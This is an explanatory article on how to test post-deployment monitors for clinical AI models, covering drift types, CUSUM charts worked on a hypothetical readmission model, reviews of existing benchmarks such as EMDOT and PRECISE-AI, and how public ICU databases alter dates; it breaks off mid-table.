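# Benchmarks for monitors of clinical AI: simulating deployment over time and across hospitals

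## What a clinical AI monitor does and how it can be tested

Clinical models are AI systems that hospitals use in patient care to read scans and estimate risks, such as the chance that a patient has sepsis or will soon be readmitted. These models learn patterns from past records, but hospitals keep changing. Patients get older, scanners get new software, and doctors adopt new guidelines. A model that worked well at launch can therefore get worse even if nobody changes it.

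A monitor is a procedure that tracks a clinical model after deployment and raises an alarm when something seems to have changed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. According to the paper, the usual substitute for a monitor is a clinician who occasionally checks average performance by hand.

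### A readmission model at ten hospitals

Suppose that ten hospitals use the same model for 36 months to predict which patients will return within 30 days of discharge. The hospitals and their numbers are invented, but this is an ordinary use of such a model. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a study of audits for clinical risk models, describes how discharge planners and case managers read the score in the last days of a stay and respond to a high one with early follow-up, home nursing, help with medication or remote monitoring. Wrongly flagged patients use up scarce nursing time, but *KAISEN* treats missed patients, who go home without the extra support, as the error to watch.

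Each hospital discharges 1,000 patients a month, and 100 of them return within 30 days. The model flags 150 patients, 60 of them correctly.

| | Returned | Did not return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of returning patients whom the model flagged, 60 of 100, or 0.60. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who return, 60 of 150, or 0.40. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged patients who do not return, 810 of 850, or 0.953. This NPV is less impressive than it looks, because a model that flagged nobody would have an NPV of 0.90.

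A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% go on to return. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, give the example of a sepsis model moved from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis to one where 20% do. The model may underestimate everyone's risk but still rank the patients correctly. They also describe a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury, in which calibration worsened while the ranking remained accurate. A monitor that tracked only the ranking would have missed the decline in calibration.

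### What a monitor can watch

A monitor can track a model's inputs (ages, laboratory results, images), its outputs (how many patients it flags, how high the predicted risks are) or its performance, which is measured by comparing predictions with what happened to the patients. Inputs and outputs are available the same day. Outcomes come late, cost money to collect or never become available, as Dolin and colleagues stress. Readmission outcomes, for example, take at least 30 days. Treatment prompted by the model may also have altered the outcomes.

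Monitors that don't need outcomes are therefore attractive. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried one on stored chest X-rays at two NHS trusts, with two commercial AI products. The monitor looked for X-rays whose image features lay far from the rest. It also tracked how often each product reported each finding, adjusted for the patient's age and sex, and how often human readers accepted the product's output. The charts of the products' findings, available for only one trust, stayed mostly flat. Reader agreement held steady at one site and rose at the other. The rise may reflect automation bias (relying too heavily on software), as the paper suggests, but agreement would also rise if readers had correctly learned that the product was good. Only outcomes could distinguish the two explanations.

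### Kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the patients, the data, or the link between data and outcome. It is usually classified by which part of the joint distribution of a patient's inputs (X) and outcome (Y) changes.

A change in the inputs, or covariate shift, alters P(X), the mix of patients and measurements, but not P(Y|X), the chance of the outcome for a patient with given inputs. This can happen when a hospital begins to admit older patients. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review from a working group at the UK medicines regulator, describes a less clear case. After a software update to mammography equipment, an unchanged AI system recalled patients at three times the earlier rate. The review classifies this as a change in the inputs, but it fits the strict definition badly,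 because P(Y|X) has also changed if the same pixel brightness no longer corresponds to the same tissue.

A change in outcome frequency, or label shift, changes P(Y) but not P(X|Y). Sick patients look the same as before, but there are more or fewer of them, as when influenza cases rise in winter.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the link between inputs and outcomes. Patients with the same inputs now have different outcomes, or at least different recorded ones. Rotalinti and colleagues give the example of the move from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, which redefined some diagnoses. In the readmission example, a new home-care scheme might prevent frail patients from being readmitted, even though their discharge records look the same as before.

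According to *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), a monitor can detect changes in the inputs without knowing outcomes, but it typically needs data with known outcomes (labelled data) to detect a change in the link between inputs and outcomes. A change in outcome frequency can show up indirectly, because a different number of sick patients also changes the mix of inputs. In the middle row of the readmission numbers below, half as many patients return, and the model catches the same share of those who return and wrongly flags the same share of those who don't. In the bottom row, the inputs stay fixed and the link weakens.

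| One hospital, one month | Returned | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Sensitivity | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 150 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.953 |
| Half as many readmissions | 50 | 125 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.977 |
| Weaker link | 100 | 150 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.941 |

When readmissions halve, the number of flags drops from 150 to 125, which a monitor of outputs could detect at once. If the link weakens instead, the model still flags 150 patients with the same characteristics as before, so a monitor can detect the change only after the outcomes come in.

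Real events usually cause more than one kind of drift. In an example from Rotalinti and colleagues, COVID-19 vaccination made the disease rarer and also changed how often it was fatal. Any of the three kinds of drift can lower performance, so a fall in performance does not identify its cause.

Not every change is harmful. Dolin and colleagues propose two statistical tests, one for whether the data have changed and one for whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ, chosen on clinical grounds. A change is harmful if it worsens the clinical model's performance by more than this tolerance, and harmless otherwise. The performance measure has to be chosen first, because the same change can be harmful on one measure and harmless on another. With a tolerance of 0.05 on sensitivity, the weaker link is harmful and the halving of readmissions is harmless, but with the same tolerance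 on PPV, both are harmful.

### How a chart turns data into an alarm

Most monitors work sequentially. They update a statistic as new data arrive and raise an alarm when it crosses a fixed limit. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, trace these methods, called control charts, to industrial manufacturing, where they were used to distinguish real changes from ordinary variation. Ordinary variation is large in hospitals. If the model misses each returning patient with probability 0.40, the number missed among 100 has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.4 × 0.6), or 4.9, so 45 missed patients in a month is within ordinary variation.

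The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations that mean little one at a time. Let x(t) be the number of missed readmissions in month t. Standardise it against the reference data, the earlier data with which the monitor compares the new:

y(t) = (x(t) − 40) / 4.9

Then update the sum:

C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + y(t) − k)

Subtracting the constant allowance k every month keeps noise from accumulating, and the maximum keeps a run of good months from masking a later bad one. The monitor raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. Common choices are h = 5 and k = 0.5, which suits a shift of one standard deviation.

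Suppose that the link weakens at one hospital at the start of month 13 (the onset of the change) and sensitivity falls from 0.60 to 0.50. The sum was zero after month 10.

| Month | Missed readmissions | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 43 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 12 | 37 | −0.61 | 0 |
| 13 | 48 | 1.63 | 1.13 |
| 14 | 52 | 2.45 | 3.08 |
| 15 | 47 | 1.43 | 4.01 |
| 16 | 51 | 2.24 | 5.76 |

In month 11 the chart adds 0.61 and subtracts 0.5, which leaves the sum at 0.11. Month 12 has few enough missed patients to push the sum below zero, so the chart resets it to zero. The sum then rises every month from month 13 and passes 5 once the figures for month 16 are included. A rule that raised an alarm only when a single month was more than three standard deviations above 40, which means at least 55 missed patients, would not have raised one by then.

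The average run length of such a chart is the average number of observations it takes to raise an alarm. For a chart with these settings that watches for shifts in both directions, *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a textbook on quality control, gives an average of 465 observations before a false alarm. A shift of two standard deviations, about the size of the one in the table, takes 4.0 observations on average to detect, and a shift of one takes 10.4. The three-standard-deviation rule takes 43.9 for the smaller shift. With one observation a month, the chart would take most of a year on average to detect a one-standard-deviation shift, such as a fall in sensitivity from 0.60 to roughly 0.55. These figures assume normally distributed data whose mean and spread are known exactly, which no hospital has.

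A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart can be updated after each case instead of at the end of the month. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for surgeons with yes-or-no outcomes, in which each case changes the sum by the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. If the chart is set up to distinguish a miss rate of 0.50 from one of 0.40, each readmission the model missed adds log(0.50/0.40), or 0.22, and each one it caught subtracts 0.18. A risk-adjusted chart replaces the common rate with each patient's expected risk, so that a run of unusually sick patients does not trigger an alarm.

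A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, calculated this trade-off for a maternity unit in Bristol, using charts of newborns with a low Apgar score, a quick rating of a baby's condition. For first-time mothers, a limit of 1 gave, on average, a false alarm of worsening after 1,730 deliveries and detected a 50% rise in the odds of a low score after 710. With a limit of 1.5, false alarms came after 4,420 deliveries and detection took 1,300.

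### Why a monitor needs a different test from a model

Researchers test a clinical model by counting its correct and incorrect predictions on patients with known outcomes, so every patient is a test case. Over 36 months the ten hospitals discharge 360,000 patients, of whom 36,000 return, which is enough to estimate the model's sensitivity very precisely.

The same records provide at most ten test cases for the monitor. Each test case is a whole history of records, because a monitor reports whether something changed and roughly when, which can't be judged from a single patient. Shuffling the order of all 360,000 discharges would leave the model's overall sensitivity unchanged but erase the change the monitor was supposed to find.

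Ten histories is a small number, and results from a single history can mislead badly. Roy and colleagues ran a CUSUM chart on synthetic patients for 16 prediction tasks to track gaps in error rates between patient groups. The random draw of patients affected whether the chart missed a shift or raised a false alarm far more than the disease did. An alarm limit tuned on one simulated cohort did not carry over to the next. A test on only one cohort could therefore have made the chart look either effective or useless.

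The other requirement is the true date of the change. Detection delay is the time from the onset of a harmful change to the first alarm. If the change began at the start of month 13, the alarm in month 16 has a delay of four months, or longer in practice because the last readmissions take another 30 days to show. If sensitivity had been falling since month 4, the same alarm came about a year late. If nothing had changed, it was a false alarm. The chart looks identical in all three cases, so no one can score the alarm without knowing the date.

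Hospital records rarely show when a change began. In the Bristol data, the chart for first-time mothers raised alarms at the 755th and 1,387th deliveries of 2005. The rate of low scores was 0.81% for the whole year, against 0.60% in the years before, so a real rise is plausible. But nobody knows when it began, so the delay before the alarms is also unknown. Cerqueira and colleagues say that real data generally have this problem, and that this is why researchers have relied so heavily on synthetic data.

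Testers can measure how quickly a monitor detects a change by introducing the change themselves. Feng and colleagues did this on a small scale with a simulated model that forecasts blood pressure, adding one new patient at each time step. They altered the relationship between inputs and outcome at step 30, and the monitoring chart crossed its limit at step 35, a delay of five patients.

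## What existing tests of monitors cover and what they leave out

Few researchers have tested clinical monitors, and those who have typically tested their own monitor on data they chose. They also set their own criteria for success, which makes it hard to compare monitors.

### How researchers choose and test monitors

*Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) reviews publications on the subject up to November 2023. The search covered four databases, citations in both directions, and the websites of regulators and standards bodies. Of 13,329 records left after removing duplicates, only 39 met the criteria, which required a publication to name a metric or statistical procedure for checking a clinical AI model repeatedly. Many others mentioned monitoring but gave no technical details.

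All 39 sources in the review by Andersen and colleagues date from 2019 or later. A third are opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third are simulation studies. Nine report that the monitor had been tested or used in clinical practice. The review probably missed some work, since nine of the 39 were found only through citations. Andersen and colleagues attribute this partly to the field's lack of a standard vocabulary. But a later review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), also found little direct evidence on live monitoring.

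Familiar measures of accuracy, such as sensitivity and PPV, were the most popular choice, described in 27 of the 39 sources. Six described calibration and three described fairness between patient groups. Few authors gave a reason for their choice, and Andersen and colleagues suspect that they followed tradition. All these accuracy measures require outcomes, and the one official guideline that the review found seems to be based on the assumption that outcomes are freely available. Each method designed specifically for monitoring clinical AI appeared in only one source, so no second team in the review had confirmed that it works.

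PPV depends heavily on how common the outcome is, so one proposal is to divide it by the share of patients who have the outcome, a ratio called lift. This needs testing, even though the reasoning seems sensible. The table below adds lift to the earlier readmission figures and includes a case where both changes happen together.

| One hospital, one month | Sensitivity | PPV | Share returning | Lift |
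|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4.0 |
| Half as many readmissions | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 4.8 |
| Weaker link | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 3.3 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 3.8 |

When readmissions halve, lift rises, so it doesn't cause a false alarm. But the rise nearly cancels out the drop caused by a real decline in the model's performance at the same time. With both changes, lift falls only from 4.0 to 3.8, although the model now misses half of the readmitted patients. A developer who tested lift on one change at a time would not notice this problem.

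### What the 9% figure counts

Dolin and colleagues took their figure of 9% for tools with a surveillance plan from *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024), a review of the public summary documents of 692 devices that the FDA approved between 1995 and 2023. It reports that 62 of the documents, or 9.0%, "contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance". The abstract of the journal version, *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, has the same wording.

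The share of devices with some kind of plan could be higher than 9%, because a prospective study is more than a plan. The count also covers only what the summaries mention, so it may miss companies that monitor their products carefully without saying so and include studies that are never finished. About three quarters of the devices are for radiology, and the count excludes models that never went through the FDA, such as those a hospital builds for its own use.

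The preprint also gives conflicting figures for the share of documents that reported race or ethnicity, with 3.6% in its results section and 14.5% in its discussion. Its surveillance figure of 9.0% does match its count of 62 out of 692, and it is decent evidence that companies rarely describe surveillance in public documents. The review did not examine whether the monitors behind those 62 studies can detect a failing model.

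### Separate tests for changed data and lost performance

Dolin and colleagues frame their two tests, for changed data and for lost performance, as formal hypothesis tests with a stated rate of false alarms. Let p₀ and p₁ be the distributions of the data before and after deployment, and M₀ and M₁ the model's performance on each. The data test compares the two distributions:

H₀: p₀ = p₁, against H₁: p₀ ≠ p₁

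The performance test compares the loss with the tolerance τ:

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ, against H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

They also describe a version of the performance test that uses a fixed floor instead of a tolerance. The two versions can give different results. If sensitivity at one hospital falls from 0.70 to 0.62, the drop exceeds a tolerance of 0.05, but sensitivity is still above a floor of 0.55.

When readmissions halve, an alarm from the data test is correct because the data did change, but an alarm from a performance test on sensitivity would be false because sensitivity is still 0.60. A benchmark that counted both alarms as "drift detected" would reward the performance test for a mistake. A benchmark therefore needs histories with harmless changes, as well as histories with harmful changes and with none.

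In the proposed workflow, the hospital first tests whether the data have changed, and tests performance only if they have. It then looks for the patient groups in which the model has got worse. This could save effort, since outcomes are hard to collect, but the later steps depend on the first test. If that test covers only inputs, the hospital will miss a weaker link between inputs and outcomes and never test performance. Dolin and colleagues therefore include a test on inputs and outcomes together. That test needs outcomes from the start, so using it to detect a weaker link doesn't save the effort of collecting them.

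A monitor with a guaranteed false-alarm rate still needs a benchmark, because the guarantee holds only under the test's assumptions. The tests proposed by Dolin and colleagues assume, among other things, that patients within each period are independent. Yet they criticise a rival method, conformal prediction, because hospital data are full of correlations over time, within sites and through treatment. The same correlations can make their own tests unreliable, and they leave explicit dependence over time to future work.

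False alarms also accumulate when tests are repeated. Suppose nothing changes and each of the ten hospitals runs the data test every month for 36 months, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. The 360 tests would produce an average of 18 false alarms. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that control errors across many tests. A simulated run without any change would show whether those methods still limit false alarms as intended on correlated hospital data.

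### Why a robustness benchmark does not test a monitor

Machine learning has had public benchmarks for changing data for some years. WILDS, released by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues in 2021, is a collection of ten datasets in which the training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice. In its medical dataset, a model learns to recognise tumour tissue on slides from three hospitals and is then tested for accuracy on slides from a hospital outside the training data. Wild-Time, by Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), trains models on earlier data and tests them on later data. Its datasets include hospital records for predicting death and readmission.

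Both benchmarks measure robustness, meaning how well a model keeps its accuracy when the data change. Suppose one readmission model's sensitivity falls from 0.60 to 0.50 after a change, while another's stays at 0.60. A robustness benchmark ranks the second model higher. A good monitor, however, should raise an alarm for the first model but not the second, so its quality doesn't depend on which model it monitors.

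The scores also leave out false alarms. A monitor that raised an alarm every day would catch every change in WILDS and Wild-Time, and only a long stretch of data without a harmful change would show that it is useless. Detection delay is just as hard to measure. The hospital records in Wild-Time come in three-year blocks, so they can't distinguish a monitor that detects a change in two weeks from one that takes two years. EMDOT, a toolkit for testing clinical models on successive periods of medical data, uses shorter periods, but it also scores the model rather than a monitor.

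The datasets can still be useful for building tests. A tester could feed a monitor slides from one hospital and then switch to slides from another, which would create a change with a known date. But the switch would affect every slide from that date on, and a monitor that detected it might still miss a new scanner that handles a tenth of the patients.

### ReclAIm, a monitor tested by its developers

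*ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) describes a system that monitors and repairs models that classify medical images. A language model directs several software agents. One compares a classifier's results on new images with its earlier test results. If any metric has fallen by more than 5%, another agent retrains the classifier on further images.

ReclAIm's developers trained 18 models on five public datasets of brain, chest and lung images. They used 60% of each dataset to build the models, 20% to stand in for new patients and 20% for retraining. ReclAIm detected a decline in performance in eight of the 18 models. In the worst case among the heart X-rays, one model's recall (sensitivity) for one class fell by 40.6%. Retraining brought that model's metrics back to within about 2% of their starting values.

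These results are weaker than they look because only one of the five datasets, the heart X-rays, was split by time. Tzanis and Klontzas divided the images in the other four at random, so the "new" patients came from the same source and period as the old ones. Six of the eight alarms came from these four datasets, and they are false alarms if the study is read as a test of drift detection. Tzanis and Klontzas acknowledge this limitation and describe the random splits mainly as a demonstration that the workflow runs and reacts when metrics differ.

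In one of the six, on chest scans for COVID-19, a model's recall for one class fell from 0.922 to 0.175. Sampling noise would be unlikely to cause so large a drop if the images were independent. But the 4,173 images come from only 210 patients, and ReclAIm counts every image separately, so a few unusual patients could change the result a lot.

The fixed threshold of 5% can also cause false alarms in small samples. At one hospital in the readmission example, measured sensitivity would fall by more than 5%, to below 0.57, in about one month in four, even if true sensitivity stayed at 0.60. ReclAIm checks several metrics, overall and for each class, and a single decline is enough to start retraining.

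ReclAIm also compares two fixed batches of images, so the study doesn't measure detection delay. It assumes that the true diagnosis is available for every new image. Tzanis and Klontzas did not compare the agents with an ordinary script that calculates the same metrics and applies the same threshold, so the study doesn't show whether a hospital needs the agents. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* presents a pipeline for evaluation before deployment and leaves real-time surveillance to future research.

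### PRECISE-AI and independent verification

A US government agency has planned a test with outside examiners. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) funds a programme for tools that detect when a clinical AI model has got worse, find out why and correct it. ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI* page divides the work into five technical areas:

1. Extract the "ground truth" about each patient automatically from clinical data.
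2. Monitor performance, find the causes of a decline and correct it.
3. Measure how uncertain a model is and communicate this to clinicians.
4. Share data between institutions and research teams.
5. Verify the results of the other areas independently.

Andersen and colleagues found nine sources that report monitors in clinical testing or use, so ARPA-H's justification for the programme, that no clinical AI model in current use receives regular testing, is too strong. Independent checks are needed even if some models are already tested regularly.

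According to ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI Frequently Asked Questions* for applicants, teams were to budget for three years from July 2025. In the first phase, each team works on two clinical uses and validates each at three sites. The second phase adds two more uses, with five sites each. An organisation that wins the verification contract can't receive an award in any other area, so it won't be testing its own monitor. This is a clear improvement on a study like ReclAIm.

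ARPA-H counts hospitals, and even outpatient clinics, in the same hospital system as separate sites, so the number of sites can overstate how varied they are. Clinics that share laboratories, record software and management may well change on the same day. Testing a monitor at three such sites would give little evidence of how it would perform at a hospital elsewhere.

The ARPA-H programme measures detection delay as "time-to-correct alarm", the time from the shift that causes a decline to its detection. Measuring it requires knowing when the shift began, which live data rarely show. ARPA-H allows simulation studies alongside real data, and simulated shifts could provide known start dates. It does not supply any data for training or testing.

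Each monitoring team also chooses its own definition of a decline and its own time window. This is practical because outcomes take longer to arrive in some clinical uses than in others, but it makes the results hard to compare. In the readmission example, a team that watched PPV would count a halving of readmissions as harmful, and a team that watched sensitivity would not. The verification team could check both claims and still not know which monitor was better.

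Outsiders cannot easily judge how the verification will work. The programme page has only one sentence about it, and the answers to applicants refer to the solicitation for the topics that a verification proposal must address.

The nonprofit ECRI's effort is at an earlier stage. In November 2026 it was looking for US hospitals to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices after deployment, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's Marcus Schabacker urged buyers to decide how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take a device offline.

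### The main tests compared

Six features would make a test of monitors realistic and reusable. Records should arrive in their original time order and come from several hospitals. The tester should know when each change began. Outcomes should arrive late, as they do in practice. The test should account for feedback, in which predictions change treatment and therefore later outcomes. Other researchers should be able to obtain the code and data. The table applies these criteria to five tests that use, or plan to use, data from real patients. One of them is FAMOS, the chest X-ray study by Luis and colleagues.

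| Test | Real time order | Several hospitals | Known change dates | Late outcomes | Feedback | Public code and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WILDS, tissue slides | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Wild-Time, hospital records | In three-year blocks | No | No | No | No | Yes, after registration for the records |
| ReclAIm (Tzanis and Klontzas) | One of five datasets | Not compared | No | No | No | Yes |
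| FAMOS (Luis and colleagues) | Charts of findings at one trust | Two | No | Outcomes not needed | Only readers' agreement with the software | No, patient data stay at each site |
| PRECISE-AI, planned (ARPA-H) | Yes, with live data | Yes, but possibly within one system | Needed for its main measure | Stand-in outcomes to shorten the wait | Can occur in live use | Open software preferred, data shared between teams |

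As of December 2026, none of these five tests has all six features, and known dates are the feature they most often lack. Simulations such as the blood pressure example of Feng and colleagues, by contrast, have exact dates but artificial patients. A test with both real records and known dates has to start from stored patient histories and add the changes to them.

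## Replaying patient records in the order they arose

A designer can test a monitor on stored patient records or on synthetic patients. Replay means feeding stored records to a clinical model and its monitor in the order they arose. The designer can leave the records unchanged or inject a change of known onset, kind and size. Alternatively, the designer can generate synthetic patients with a computer program, as Feng and colleagues did for their blood pressure example.

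| Source of patients | Realism | True dates of changes | Privacy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records, unaltered | Highest | Mostly unknown | Restricted access, often with altered dates | Low with a suitable public dataset, otherwise months of work |
| Real records with injected changes | Real patients, artificial change | Known for the injected change only | As above | As above, plus the design of the changes |
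| Synthetic patients | Only as good as the program | Known exactly | Few limits if the program uses no real records | Cheap to run, hard to make convincing |

Preparing real records for release takes a lot of work. *A guide to sharing open healthcare data* (de Kok, Armengol de la Hoz and colleagues, 2023) reports that three open databases of European hospital patients took four person-months each and a fourth took eight. Synthetic patients generated from hand-written rules avoid this work. A program that learns to generate patients from real records may reproduce some of those records, so it needs its own privacy check.

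Real records with injected changes are the best basis for most tests, but synthetic patients are still useful for checking a monitor's false-alarm rate under ideal conditions.

### How EMDOT simulates past deployments

The most direct template for a replay is EMDOT, a toolkit that Zhou, Chen and Lipton developed in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (2023). It measures how a model trained at some past date would have performed in the following years. Researchers rarely check this. In an appendix, Zhou, Chen and Lipton review 57 papers from two years of a conference on machine learning for health and from the journal *Radiology*. Only one clearly split its data by time. Another 53 ignored time, and three did not explain their split well enough to tell.

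With yearly data on cancer patients, EMDOT works as follows:

1. Choose a simulated deployment date, such as 1990, and set aside all later records.
2. Split the earlier patients at random into groups for training, tuning and testing. Train the model either on all years so far or on a sliding window of the last four, 1987 to 1990.
3. Test the model on the held-out patients from 1990.
4. Test the same model, unchanged, on all patients from 1991, then on those from 1992, and so on to the end of the data. In 1992 the model is two years stale.
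5. Move the deployment date forward by a year and start again.

Zhou and colleagues applied this to six sources of data.

| Data | Outcome | Period | Time step | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEER cancer registries (breast, colon, lung) | Survival for five years | 1975–2013 | Year | 1,173,830 |
| National COVID-19 cases | Death | March 2020–May 2022 | Month | 941,140 |
| COVID-19 patients in southwestern Pennsylvania | Death within 90 days | March 2020–February 2022 | Month | 35,293 |
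| MIMIC-IV, intensive care | Death in intensive care | 2009–2020 | Year (approximate) | 53,050 |
| Liver transplant candidates | Death within 180 days | 2005–2017 | Year | 143,709 |
| MIMIC-CXR, chest X-rays | 14 labels | 2010–2018 | Year (approximate) | 376,204 |

They scored the models by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Models trained on a random sample from the whole period mostly scored higher than any model a hospital could have had at the time.

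Random splits can also favour a model whose performance declines as it ages. On all three cancer tasks, a neural network had the highest or joint highest AUROC under random splits. Simple logistic regression overtook it once the models were four years old for lung cancer and five for colon cancer. For breast cancer this took 30 years, which is too long to matter much in practice. Models trained on all past years generally held up better than those trained on only the last four, except on the national COVID-19 data.

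The sharpest changes in the lung cancer results coincide with changes in how the registries coded their data. In 1983 the registries adopted a scheme for recording the extent of disease. They replaced it with another in 1988 and dropped the second scheme in 2003. AUROC rose when new fields appeared, and models that relied on those fields got worse when they disappeared.

EMDOT lets models train on outcomes before they would have been known, which a test of monitors should not allow. A cancer model with a deployment date of 1990 is trained on patients diagnosed that year, although nobody could know until 1995 whether they had survived for five years. If a benchmark gave a monitor outcomes this early, the monitor would seem to detect problems faster than it could in a hospital.

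EMDOT evaluates models, not monitors, so it has no alarms to score. A benchmark designer could reuse its procedure by keeping the 1990 model fixed and showing the monitor the patients from 1991 onwards. With a four-year window, the cancer data allow 35 deployment dates that leave at least one later year for testing. But 25 of these deployments span the same coding change in 2003, so detecting it in all of them would be closer to passing one test than 25.

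### The 2008 change of record system in MIMIC-III

EMDOT follows an earlier study, *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019). That study used 21,877 stays from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care patients at one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In 2008 the hospital replaced its record system, CareVue, with MetaVision, and the codes for measurements changed. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045.

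Nestor and colleagues trained models to predict death in intensive care and retrained them every year on all earlier data. When a random forest, which combines many decision trees, used the 181 raw codes as inputs, its AUROC fell by up to 0.29 from its first test year. When the researchers grouped the codes by hand into 68 clinical concepts, for example by combining the two heart rate codes, the largest fall was 0.06.

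For logistic regression, the largest losses in AUROC were 0.13 with raw codes and 0.01 with grouped codes. If the tolerance is 0.05, the new record system counts as harmful only for the model that used raw codes. A designer who replays a historical event therefore has to determine whether the event was harmful for each clinical model separately.

The event is also an easy test for a monitor. A short script that counted missing inputs would probably have detected within days that the old heart rate code was missing. Detecting it is weak evidence of how well a monitor would handle a gradual change in treatment.

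### Updates to the clinical model

Hospitals and vendors may update a clinical model during the period that a benchmark simulates. An update can change its predictions even if the patients stay the same, so replaying records through one fixed model leaves out a source of both real failures and false alarms.

*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) compared four retraining policies using data from 496 children and young people with type 1 diabetes. The model predicted which weeks would bring more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar. The researchers divided each of four datasets into six batches by date, then either left the model unchanged or retrained it on the latest batch, on a random sample of all earlier batches, or on all earlier data. Average AUROC was about 0.61 with no retraining or retraining on the latest batch,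 and about 0.65 with the other two policies, which is still weak.

Up to 7% of predictions flipped between high and low risk from one version to the next. Unstable predictions affected 5.4% of participants from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones. Bilionis and colleagues write that retraining on the latest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups. Their averages do not fully support this, since that policy had the smallest gap in sensitivity between boys and girls, at 0.13, compared with 0.16 to 0.21 for the other policies.

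At one hospital in the readmission example, a flip rate of 7% would change the flags of 70 of the 1,000 patients each month. If 35 patients gain a flag and 35 lose one, the total stays at 150, and a monitor that counts flags detects no change, even if sensitivity has fallen. If all 70 gain a flag, the total rises to 220 and the monitor may raise an alarm, although the patients are the same as before.

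A replay needs an update schedule that gives the date of each new model version, the data used to train it, and whether the monitor gets new reference data at that point. Every monitor in a comparison should use the same schedule. If alarms triggered retraining instead, each monitor would be tested on a different model after its first alarm, and later results would be hard to compare.

The batches in the diabetes study would not suit a test of monitors. Bilionis and colleagues put all of a participant's data in the batch of that participant's first record, and some participants have 57 weeks of data. A training batch can therefore contain data recorded later than some of the data in the next test batch. To test a monitor, the designer should assign each record to a batch by its own date.

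### Shifted and coarsened dates

Public datasets often hide the true dates to protect patients. According to MIT's documentation, MIMIC-III shifts dates consistently for each patient but randomly between patients. Two people treated in the same week can therefore appear decades apart. *Rethinking clinical prediction* (2018) points out that a model may then be trained on newer care than it is tested on. Nestor and colleagues could avoid this only because a special agreement gave them the true years.

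*MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes a partial solution in the successor database. The database still shifts each patient's dates by a random amount, but it gives the true three-year period, such as 2011–2013, for one shifted year per patient. In exchange, MIT explains, it no longer preserves the season or the day of the week. Later admissions can also be dated only to within a three-year period. In MIT's example, a patient's shifted year 2153 stands for 2008, 2009 or 2010, so an admission in 2154 took place between 2009 and 2011.

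By contrast, the eICU database covers 208 US hospitals but only two years (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, *eICU Collaborative Research Database*, 2019). Its main patient table gives the year and clock time of discharge but not the month or day (MIT, *patient*). There is also no systematic way to order a patient's hospital stays within a year. A designer therefore could not tell who returned within 30 days, which rules out the readmission example. MIMIC-IV does preserve the intervals between a patient's admissions.

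European databases differ just as much in the dates they keep. SICdb keeps only the year of admission (Rodemund, Kokoefer and colleagues, 2023, *Salzburg Intensive Care database (SICdb), a freely accessible intensive care database*). AmsterdamUMCdb gives all dates relative to admission, according to de Kok and colleagues. Senosy, Pierrakos and colleagues (2025) were still able to compare its patients from 2003–2009 with those from 2010–2016 in *Effects of secular changes in tidal volume and respiratory rate*.

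Faltys, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *HiRID, a high time-resolution ICU dataset*, preserved the season, weekday and time of day but not the year. Where the hospital had changed units, they also converted measurements to the latest unit, because the old units would have revealed roughly when a patient was there. This removed the unit changes from the data, although a monitor should detect such changes.

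| Database | Hospitals | Period | Finest time order between patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, version 3.1 | 1 | 2008–2022 | About three years |
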